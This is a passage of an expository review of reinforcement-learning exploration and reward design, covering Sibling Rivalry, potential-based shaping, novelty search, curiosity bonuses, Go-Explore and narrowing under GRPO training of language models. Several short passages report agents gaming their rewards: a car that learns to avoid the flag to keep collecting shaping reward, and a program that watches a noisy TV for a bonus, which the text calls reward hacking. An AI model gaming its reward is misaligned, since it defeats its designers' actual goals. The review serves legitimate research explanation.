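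Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this problem in several simulated tasks. In their basic version, an attempt earned 1 if it ended at the goal, and otherwise lost an amount equal to its final distance from the goal. Their remedy, which they call Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Each attempt treats the place where the other one ended as a place to avoid. An attempt that falls short earns

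min(0, e − d),

where d is its final distance from the goal and e is its final distance from the other attempt.

Suppose one attempt ends at the wall, 1 metre from the goal. If its sibling ends 1.5 metres from the goal and 0.5 metres from the first attempt, the sibling earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If the sibling ends 4 metres from both the goal and the first attempt, it earns 4 − 4 = 0. Under the plain distance reward, the farther sibling would have scored worse than the nearer one, at −4 compared with −1.5. The algorithm also usually leaves the closer attempt in each pair out of training unless it reached the goal, because the policy is likely to get stuck where that attempt ended.

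The researchers compared this method with the plain distance reward in two mazes, one for a moving point and one for a simulated four-legged robot. They also tried two methods that use only a pass-or-fail reward. One adds a curiosity bonus. The other, hindsight relabelling, treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

| Training method | Runs that found the goal in the point maze | Runs that found the goal in the robot maze |
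|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pass-or-fail reward with a curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Pass-or-fail reward with hindsight relabelling | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, but with low success rates |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A distance reward can leave a program stuck even when no wall is in the way. In another task, a program moved around a grid of 169 squares, all initially off, and switched squares on or off to match a picture. The reward was higher when fewer squares differed from the picture. If the picture has 20 squares on, for example, 88 percent of the squares should stay off, so switching squares at random mostly lowers the reward. With the distance reward, the program soon learned not to switch any squares and never made progress. Likewise, a program building structures in Minecraft learned within about 1,000 attempts never to place a block. Programs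 trained with Sibling Rivalry learned both tasks. People at the lemonade stand faced a similar difficulty when they considered moving to the school.

Sibling Rivalry works only with a measure of distance and a simulator, or some other way to repeat an attempt from the same start. The researchers tested it in U-shaped corridors of increasing length. In the longest ones, nearly every point on the route was further from the goal than the trap was, and the method worked only with a carefully chosen setting for when to learn from the closer attempt. In the mazes, though, the distance reward did help once the researchers added pressure to end up somewhere different.

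### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement learning systems keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward they will eventually earn by taking a given action in a given situation. After each move, the system updates the estimate based on the result. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a system as adding the potential to its initial estimates.

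In Q-learning, a common method of this kind, the size of each adjustment depends on the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. With shaping, this difference is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. The terms can be regrouped as

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

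The shaped system makes the same adjustment as an unshaped system whose estimates are each higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two systems therefore continue to make identical adjustments. If their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, they also choose actions with the same probabilities, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the estimate for every action available in a situation.

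Initial estimates strongly affect exploration. Suppose a system expects every action to earn 10 when the best one earns 5. Whatever it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to something it has not tried. If it expects every action to earn 0, the first one to earn 1 looks better than all the others, and the system may stick with it. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, when actions have predictable outcomes, a system with optimistic estimates finds a goal in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the task. If the estimates are too low, the time can grow exponentially, as it does for random choices in the maze. A poorly chosen potential could therefore make search much slower, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

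Initial estimates can also be too optimistic, which limits the usefulness of even perfect guidance. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, one that already contains the solution. The best actions then have a shaped value of zero, and all others have a lower value. If the system's estimates also start at zero, trying a best action leaves its estimate level with those of untried actions, so the system has no basis for preferring it. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves the problem, because the estimate for a best action rises above the rest as soon as the system tries it.

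The equivalence applies only when the two systems have the same experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls this condition unrealistically strict and cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up systems that build a model of their environment. Shaping is also more practical in large tasks, because designers can't easily build their knowledge into a neural network's initial estimates.

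Evidence from more realistic tasks is less impressive than the theory. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a simulated humanoid robot learned to run only slightly sooner with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that the results depended less on the size of the extra rewards. Most successful work in robotics has used extra rewards without the guarantee.

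### When a different reward works better

Ng and colleagues wanted to add reward without changing which policy is best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a designer might do better by training a system on a different reward altogether. Reward usually both measures how well a system has done and guides its learning, and they proposed separating these two functions. They compared this with evolution, in which animals that enjoy exploring may leave more offspring even though exploring is not itself reproduction.

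The optimal reward is the one that gives the best results by the designer's own measure. Formally, it is

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens to a system that learns from reward r, F(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over the environments the system may face. The designer chooses r from a set of candidates that includes the designer's own measure. By definition, then, the best candidate can't do worse than that measure. What the experiments can show is how much better it does, and why.

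*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which a simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could not see worms from a distance, and it planned its moves as if only its current surroundings mattered, so it could not take into account where it had already looked. The designer judged the bird by how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

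| What the bird was rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and doing things it had not done recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its faulty model led it to expect food where it had eaten before. The best reward gave 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action the bird had not taken recently in the same place. An action last taken there ten steps earlier earned about six times as much as eating. This made the bird search the corridors systematically throughout its life. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have had this lasting effect, because its influence disappears as the system learns.

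In another experiment, researchers tried 54,000 different rewards for an agent that lived in a grid with two boxes. The best one gave the agent slightly more reward for opening a box than for being hungry anywhere else. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps. The agent played with them anyway, and by the time food appeared it knew how to reach and open them. Some of the other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

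### Why the best reward depends on the learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that a different reward helps by making up for a system's limitations. They tested this by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how far ahead it could plan. Depending on where it was, the bird needed to plan as many as eight steps ahead to reach food. With no planning, it acted at random whatever its reward, and with eight or more steps, it did perfectly well with the reward for eating. A different reward helped only at depths in between. At some of those depths, it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a system with no limitations never benefits from a different reward.

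The best reward sometimes helped by discouraging the bird from exploring a place it could not understand. In a grid with a dark room, the bird could not tell the room's two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out on the same side because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions and a large penalty for being in places that the bird predicted badly. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 when rewarded only for eating.

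This is the closest formal counterpart to the case for learning goals, since students in the phone simulation whose goal was to find strategies also did better on a measure their goal didn't mention. The pattern across planning depths also resembles some of the human results. Learning goals did not help people who already knew the task, and they made little difference in the very complex shirt factory.

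The resemblance has limits, however. The experimenters built most of these environments to expose a particular weakness and chose each reward by testing many candidates against the designer's measure, whereas goal researchers write a goal in advance and hope it suits the task. The theory also does not favour rewards for learning over rewards for results. In another test, a program had to swing a jointed arm above a line as quickly as possible, and the reward that worked best was based mostly on the height of the arm's tip, which is a measure of progress.

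Finding a good reward also takes a lot of computation. If a designer has to train a system thousands of times to choose its reward, the system may no longer need the reward's help. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) therefore introduces a method that adjusts the reward while the system runs, using the system's own experience.

### Rewarding progress that cannot be lost

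Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, bring potential-based shaping and rewards for exploration into one theory. They treat everything a system has observed as part of its situation, and divide the value of that situation into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀).

Here V is the total reward an ideal learner could expect from place s, h is what it has observed so far, and h₀ is what it knew at the start. The bracketed part is the value of information, meaning how much the learner's experience has improved its prospects. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is how promising the place would be to a learner that had discovered nothing yet. In a maze, searching an empty part has information value because it leaves less to search, while standing next to a known exit has opportunity value.

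An extra reward helps when it makes up for something the system undervalues. A reward for getting closer to the goal draws the system to positions that seem to offer a better chance of reaching it, but this is misleading when a wall blocks the way, because being nearby is then worth little. Rewards for novelty encourage the system to gather information, and they mislead it when what it discovers is useless for the task.

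Lidayan and colleagues then let the potential depend on the system's whole history, instead of only its present situation. They tested this in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The car can't drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. The researchers gave extra reward in three ways:

| Extra reward | Result |
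|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The car climbed further early on, but learned to avoid the flag and collect more extra reward |
| Change in that distance, as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| Increase in the greatest distance reached so far | The car explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner |

Suppose the car climbs 3 units, rolls back to the bottom and then climbs 5. The ordinary potential adds 3 to the reward, subtracts 3 and then adds 5. The car loses reward whenever it rolls back to build momentum, which may explain why this potential didn't help. The potential based on the car's record height adds 3, then nothing, then 2. The researchers smoothed the record so that a single lucky climb would not count in full. The car keeps the reward for its earlier climb when it rolls back, much as a student keeps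 a strategy that fails to raise market share this year.

The hill has a limited width, so the record can't keep rising. Lidayan and colleagues proved that when a potential never falls and has an upper limit, it eventually has almost no effect on which policy is best. The extra reward can therefore encourage discovery early in training without permanently competing with the task's own reward. For the same reason, it doesn't suit a problem like the bird's, where worms keep appearing in new places and the search never ends.

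They also found a case where exploring less helped. They trained a system to learn quickly which of two levers to pull in games of only ten pulls each. One lever paid out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Early in training, the system switched levers too often. The researchers counted how often it pulled whichever lever had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the system learned the best strategy sooner. When they rewarded the count directly, the system learned to keep pulling that lever, even when it was the worse one and had paid out by chance.

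## Do systems rewarded for novelty or learning find more than systems rewarded for results?

Reward shaping keeps the target and adds guidance towards it. Other methods reward a system for novelty or learning, and some of them leave the target out of the reward. In certain mazes and video games, systems trained with these methods find solutions that systems rewarded only for results almost never find. On many other tasks, the methods make little difference or worsen performance.

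### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared the two approaches with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm let the networks with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it ended to the exit. In the other version, called novelty search, the score came from three steps:

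1. Describe what the robot did. In the maze, the description was simply the place where it ended.
2. Measure how far that place is from the places where other robots ended, including an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. Breed from the robots that ended furthest from the others, and add the most unusual ones to the archive.

The novelty of a robot is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

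(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, d₂ the distance to the next, and so on. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots ended 1 metre and 2 metres along a corridor. A robot that ends at 1.5 metres has a novelty of (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25, while one that ends at 4 metres has a novelty of (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. The position of the exit doesn't affect either number. The researchers used it only to check whether a robot had solved the maze, so that they could end the run.

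They ran each method 40 times in two mazes, and added a version that chose parents at random.

| What earned a high score | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ending close to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lead close to the exit, and a robot has to move away from the exit to find the real route. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better there than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, novelty search needed to test 18,274 robots on average, while rewarding closeness required testing 56,334.

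Later experiments found the same pattern in other deceptive mazes. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a search for the exit failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, a related method that rewards behaviour for departing from recent trends, succeeded in 67.

Lehman and Stanley also tried to evolve a two-legged robot that could walk. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots from a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other search.

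### Why an ambitious objective can mislead

Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps leading to a difficult goal often look nothing like the goal. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, a step that a reward for progress would discourage because it seems to make matters worse.

The walking robot has a similar problem. At first, every robot falls over, and a reward for distance favours the one that falls furthest. Swinging the legs back and forth is a step towards walking, but a robot that tries it may fall sooner and score less. Novelty search keeps that robot if its fall is unlike earlier ones. Once the search has found the simple ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright longer to do anything new.

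*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalizes this, arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of progress towards it can guide the search. This is plausible when nobody knows which steps lead to the objective.

Even where a reward for progress fails, novelty search may not succeed. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the reward for closeness to the goal in 2 of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. A robot that wandered outside kept reaching new places without learning anything about the maze.

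### Does the objective come back in through the measure?

A search for novelty needs a measure of which differences count, and the designer's choice of measure can reintroduce part of the objective. Lehman and Stanley described robots by their final positions because the goal in the maze was to reach a certain place. A measure based on how often a robot turned would not directly reward it for reaching new places. The researchers acknowledge that the measure has to suit the task.

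They tested how much this choice mattered. Recording a robot's position 200 times during each attempt did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found the exit. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could have the same description.

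Novelty search seems to need a measure that distinguishes between the places a robot must pass through, though the measure doesn't have to be finely tuned. Every successful version in the maze recorded where the robot went. Choosing to measure position requires some knowledge of the task, but much less than knowing the route.

Novelty search resembles a learning goal even less than an exploration bonus does, because it ignores the objective. The search that rewarded closeness to the objective is more like a do-your-best goal than a performance goal, because it rewarded every small gain.

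### Rewarding surprise

The simplest exploration bonus is based on how many times the system has visited a place. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Counting past visits to each screen is of little use in a video game, because the same screen rarely appears twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) instead describes a way to estimate how familiar a screen is. One test used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles and may need hundreds of correct moves to earn the next reward. After 50 million frames, a program given a bonus for unfamiliar screens had reached 15 rooms, while one without the bonus had reached two.

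A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. The program learns to predict what will happen after each action, and its bonus is the size of its error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, without showing them the score. The programs outscored one that acted at random in about 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen.

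The researchers suggest that this is partly due to how people design games. In Breakout, for instance, the player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the scene less predictable. Losing every life brings back the familiar full wall, so a program rewarded for surprise also benefits from staying alive. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the program did worse than random play, so pursuing novelty does not always lead to a good score.

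Burda and colleagues also built a maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the far end. Programs trained on that reward alone never found it, but programs that also received the surprise bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

### When noise captures the bonus

Surprise is a poor guide when part of the world is random. Suppose a program earns a bonus equal to its prediction error, and it predicts a coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A prediction of 0.5 is always wrong by 0.5, however many tosses the program has seen. The bonus for anything it can learn to predict eventually disappears, but the bonus for the coin toss stays at 0.5.

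Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because the program would also keep watching a screen that showed random images. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel. Programs learned much more slowly, although some still reached the goal after long training. Lidayan and colleagues describe watching the television as reward hacking, since it earns the bonus without providing useful information.

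Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to avoid the problem by changing what the program has to predict. Their method uses two neural networks. The first uses fixed random settings to turn each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the program has seen. Its error is low on familiar screens and high on new ones, so the error measures novelty. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the second network doesn't have to predict a random outcome.

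This bonus raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. It also often led the program to keep taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, after it had collected the rewards it had learned to get. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and survive.

### Rewarding learning progress

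Another solution to the noise problem is to reward a reduction in error. If e is the program's error before it learns from an experience and e′ is its error afterwards, the reward for learning progress is

e − e′.

Once the program has learned that a coin is fair, its error averages 0.5 before and after another toss, so the reward averages zero. The program also earns nothing in a fully familiar room, because it has no error left to reduce. In a room it is beginning to understand, it might reduce its error from 0.5 to 0.3 and earn 0.2. The reward therefore favours things the program can still learn.

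Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding both surprise and improvement in 1991. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea of rewarding shrinking errors to guard against noise to that work and to a 2007 paper by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. Burda and colleagues agree that rewarding learning progress addresses the noise problem, but say that progress usually takes too much computation to measure in large tasks.

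*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Each square on the left showed a fixed pattern, while each square on the right showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the program could predict the patterns on the left.

| What the program was rewarded for | Remaining error on the left half |
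|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar images, measured with random networks | 6.84 |
| Squares it had visited less often | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions, measured with random networks | 2.22 |
| Learning progress, with an estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |

The program rewarded for surprise spent nearly all its time among the random patterns. Random networks did not prevent this when they took the images as input, because each random image was new.

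Rewarding learning progress largely avoided the trap, but it still did slightly worse than moving at random. The change in error after a single observation is a noisy measurement, so the reward was unreliable. Bhaskara and Wang improved it by training a separate network to estimate how much error would remain once learning had finished, and rewarding only the error above that level. Random movement did well here because the grid had no walls. The experiment measured how well each program learned about its surroundings and gave it no other task.

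### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier exploration methods had two other weaknesses. A program could lose track of a promising area after using up the bonus there. It could also fail to get back to that area, because it explored by taking random actions, and one wrong move on the way may be fatal.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It chooses a promising situation, restores the game to that point, explores from there with random actions and adds any new situations to the archive. For each situation, it keeps the best route found so far, such as the one with the highest score. A second stage uses these routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can play without restoring saved games, even when the game adds randomness.

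The table compares its results with those of Burda and colleagues' random-network bonus on six games where reward is hard to find.

| Game | Reward for score only | Random-network bonus added | Go-Explore | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 1,187 |
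| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |

When the researchers grouped situations by facts that matter in the game, such as the room number and the keys the player holds, the score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. As in novelty search, the designer's description of what counts as different strongly affected the results.

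Go-Explore is good evidence for exploring widely but weaker evidence for setting the target aside, because it uses the score to choose which routes to keep and its second stage trains directly on the score. It can also restore saved games, a major advantage that a bonus for rarely visited situations does not provide. When a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, Go-Explore quickly found successful routes. A program with such a bonus found none after a billion frames, even though it used the same description of situations.

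### Do the bonuses help outside one famous game?

Many studies of exploration bonuses used Montezuma's Revenge and often changed the learning algorithm or the length of training along with the bonus. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained every version for 200 million frames. They compared these versions with a simple method that chooses a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action that seems best.

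The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where random actions did poorly. But on five of the six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as occasional random actions. On easier games, one bonus based on estimated visit counts usually lowered the score, while two based on prediction error made little difference. A bonus can do harm on easier games because it rewards the program for something other than winning.

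The fuller study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to the whole set of Atari games and reached a similar conclusion. Tuning the bonuses for the easy games did not change that conclusion, and training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms may explain much of the progress researchers had credited to exploration.

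Burda and colleagues report large gains in Venture and Private Eye, which seems to conflict with this finding. But they used a different learning algorithm, trained for longer and combined the bonus with other techniques that the 2019 comparison left out. Both results can be right if a bonus mainly makes up for a particular algorithm's weaknesses. The hungry bird's best reward similarly depended on how far ahead it could plan. Neither result is evidence against Go-Explore, which does not work by adding a bonus.

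### Are these tasks like the ones people faced?

The bonuses help most when ordinary attempts earn no reward and when reaching new situations tends to bring the system closer to one. Few of the human tasks fit this description. Air traffic trainees earned points for every landing, and students in the phone simulation saw their market share every year. Both groups had plenty of feedback, but they didn't know how their decisions combined to produce it.

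The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their program rarely found this strategy, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points. The bonus helped the program explore the effects of short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that depend on several choices far apart in time.

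The lemonade stand is closer to the deceptive maze, and rewarding people for trying new combinations might have led more of them to the school. But there were so many possible combinations that they could also have kept trying new ones without getting there, like the robots that wandered outside the maze walls.

A reward for novelty would probably have made the students worse at predicting stock prices, because they already changed strategies too often. A reward for learning progress would suit that task better, at least in principle, because it would reward them for predicting more accurately rather than for trying another rule.

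### Searching with language models

Researchers now combine language models with evolutionary search. A model writes new versions of a program, rather than the algorithm changing it at random. The algorithm tests each version and uses the best ones as starting points for the next round. The model's training already gives it a good deal of information about which changes might work, which may affect how much rewarding novelty helps.

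Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of search in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, testing 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes, finding equations that fit data and writing programs that pack items into bins. Models that produced more novel solutions did not get better final results. The best predictor of success was how often a model made an improvement, even a small one. Successful models gradually concentrated their search on one promising area, and novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search stayed concentrated.

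This is evidence that more variety is not always better. Novelty did not predict success in a search for results, though a model that produced many unusual solutions may also have been worse at improving them. The experiment did not test what the same models would find if they were rewarded for novelty, because every run chose its starting points from the highest-scoring fifth of solutions.

Some systems pursue both novelty and results. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), a language model writes programs meant to help groups of simulated agents innovate together. At each step, the algorithm prompts the model either to improve an existing program or to propose a fundamentally different strategy. Programs that score well are more likely to become starting points, but every program that runs correctly stays in the archive, even if its score is low.

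With language models, researchers instead use learning progress to choose what a system should practise next. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the usual measure as the size of the recent change in performance on a goal. A rise in success from 30 to 50 percent counts as 20 points. A fall from 50 to 30 percent counts the same, so the system returns to skills it is losing. A goal that stays at 0 percent or 99 percent scores zero.

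Testing an agent on each of thousands of possible goals often enough to measure its progress would take too long. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent instead learns to estimate its past and present ability on each goal, and uses the difference to decide what to practise.

Recent progress on a goal is also weak evidence of whether learning it will help with others. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, added a language model's estimates of how useful each skill would be later and whether practising it now was likely to work. They tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. The benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the system transferred learning between goals.

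## Does training on a fixed pass-or-fail reward narrow language models?

Developers usually train language models in mathematics and programming on a pass-or-fail reward that does not depend on novelty or learning progress. After this training, models solve more problems on the first attempt. But several studies have found that the models also use fewer methods and can lose the ability to solve problems they used to solve occasionally.

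### How group-based training works

The most common method in this research is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the check scores each one. The training algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer,

(r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As with the turns of a walk through the maze, training reinforces every token in an above-average answer. A pointless detour in a correct answer therefore gets the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

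As with the maze program, a rare success counts more than a common one. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, m is 0.0625 and s is about 0.24, so that answer has an advantage of 3.87. If 15 of the 16 are correct, each of them has an advantage of 0.26.

This seems to favour exploration, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so it has to find the rare success first. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 answers has about a 1.6 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of containing at least one success.

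GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. At the usual setting, it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token at 50 percent can therefore rise to 60 percent, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent.

### Why one successful method crowds out another

Suppose a model has three ways of tackling a problem. Methods X and Y always give the correct answer, and method Z never does. The model uses X 60 percent of the time, Y 10 percent and Z 30 percent, so its average reward is 0.7.

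The model stores a score for each method and is more likely to use methods with higher scores. On average, training changes each score in proportion to how often the model uses the method, multiplied by the method's reward minus the average reward. The table shows the effect of one large update.

| Method | Probability before | Reward minus average | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
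| X (correct) | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 67.5% |
| Y (correct) | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.7% |
| Z (wrong) | 30% | −0.7 | −0.21 | 22.8% |

Y always succeeds and earns the same reward as X, but the model uses X more often, so X's score rises six times as much and Y becomes slightly less likely. Entropy falls from 1.30 to 1.20 bits. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 99 percent of the time, it will use Y only about 3 percent of the time.

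In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a general rule that reinforcing an already likely choice lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so most reinforcement goes to likely choices and entropy falls.

Penalising mistakes doesn't reverse this narrowing. When training makes a wrong token less likely, the other tokens share the probability it loses, and the ones that are already common gain most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two effects form a loop in which the model samples a correct alternative less often as it becomes rarer, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

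A model trained on a fixed pass-or-fail reward comes to use mainly whichever successful method it already used most often. The students who predicted stock prices had almost the opposite problem, because they dropped rules before they could tell whether the rules worked.

### More first-time successes, fewer solvable problems

The usual test for narrowing is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is

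1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 5 percent before training. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average for the two problems.

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.500 |
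| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

The trained model does better with up to four attempts and worse with five or more. Which model is better depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer among many attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests can, but someone asking for advice usually can't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to base models and to the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

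The researchers also followed one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while its pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems and gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' advantage.

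To test whether low entropy was the whole cause, they also made a trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding randomness to each word evidently does not restore every solution that training suppressed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved problems beyond its base model's reach. The evidence that trained models use only reasoning already available to the base model is less direct. It comes partly from an analysis of answers to two problems, which showed that the base model was likely to write the trained model's answers. A pass@k of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves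 it once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 64 attempts about 94 percent of the time.

### Does improvement stop when entropy runs out?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming. Unless the researchers intervened, entropy fell sharply at the start and then continued towards zero. In runs of 2,400 training steps, on average 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200. They found that a simple curve fitted the relationship between the two:

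R = b − a × e^H,

where R is performance on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. With made-up values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, performance is 0.34 when entropy is 0.6, 0.46 when entropy is 0.2 and 0.50 when entropy reaches zero. The curve therefore predicts a ceiling of b − a, and Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward.

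A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains or that running out of it stops them. Entropy and performance both change quickly early in training and slowly later, so they would follow a common curve even if something else drove both.

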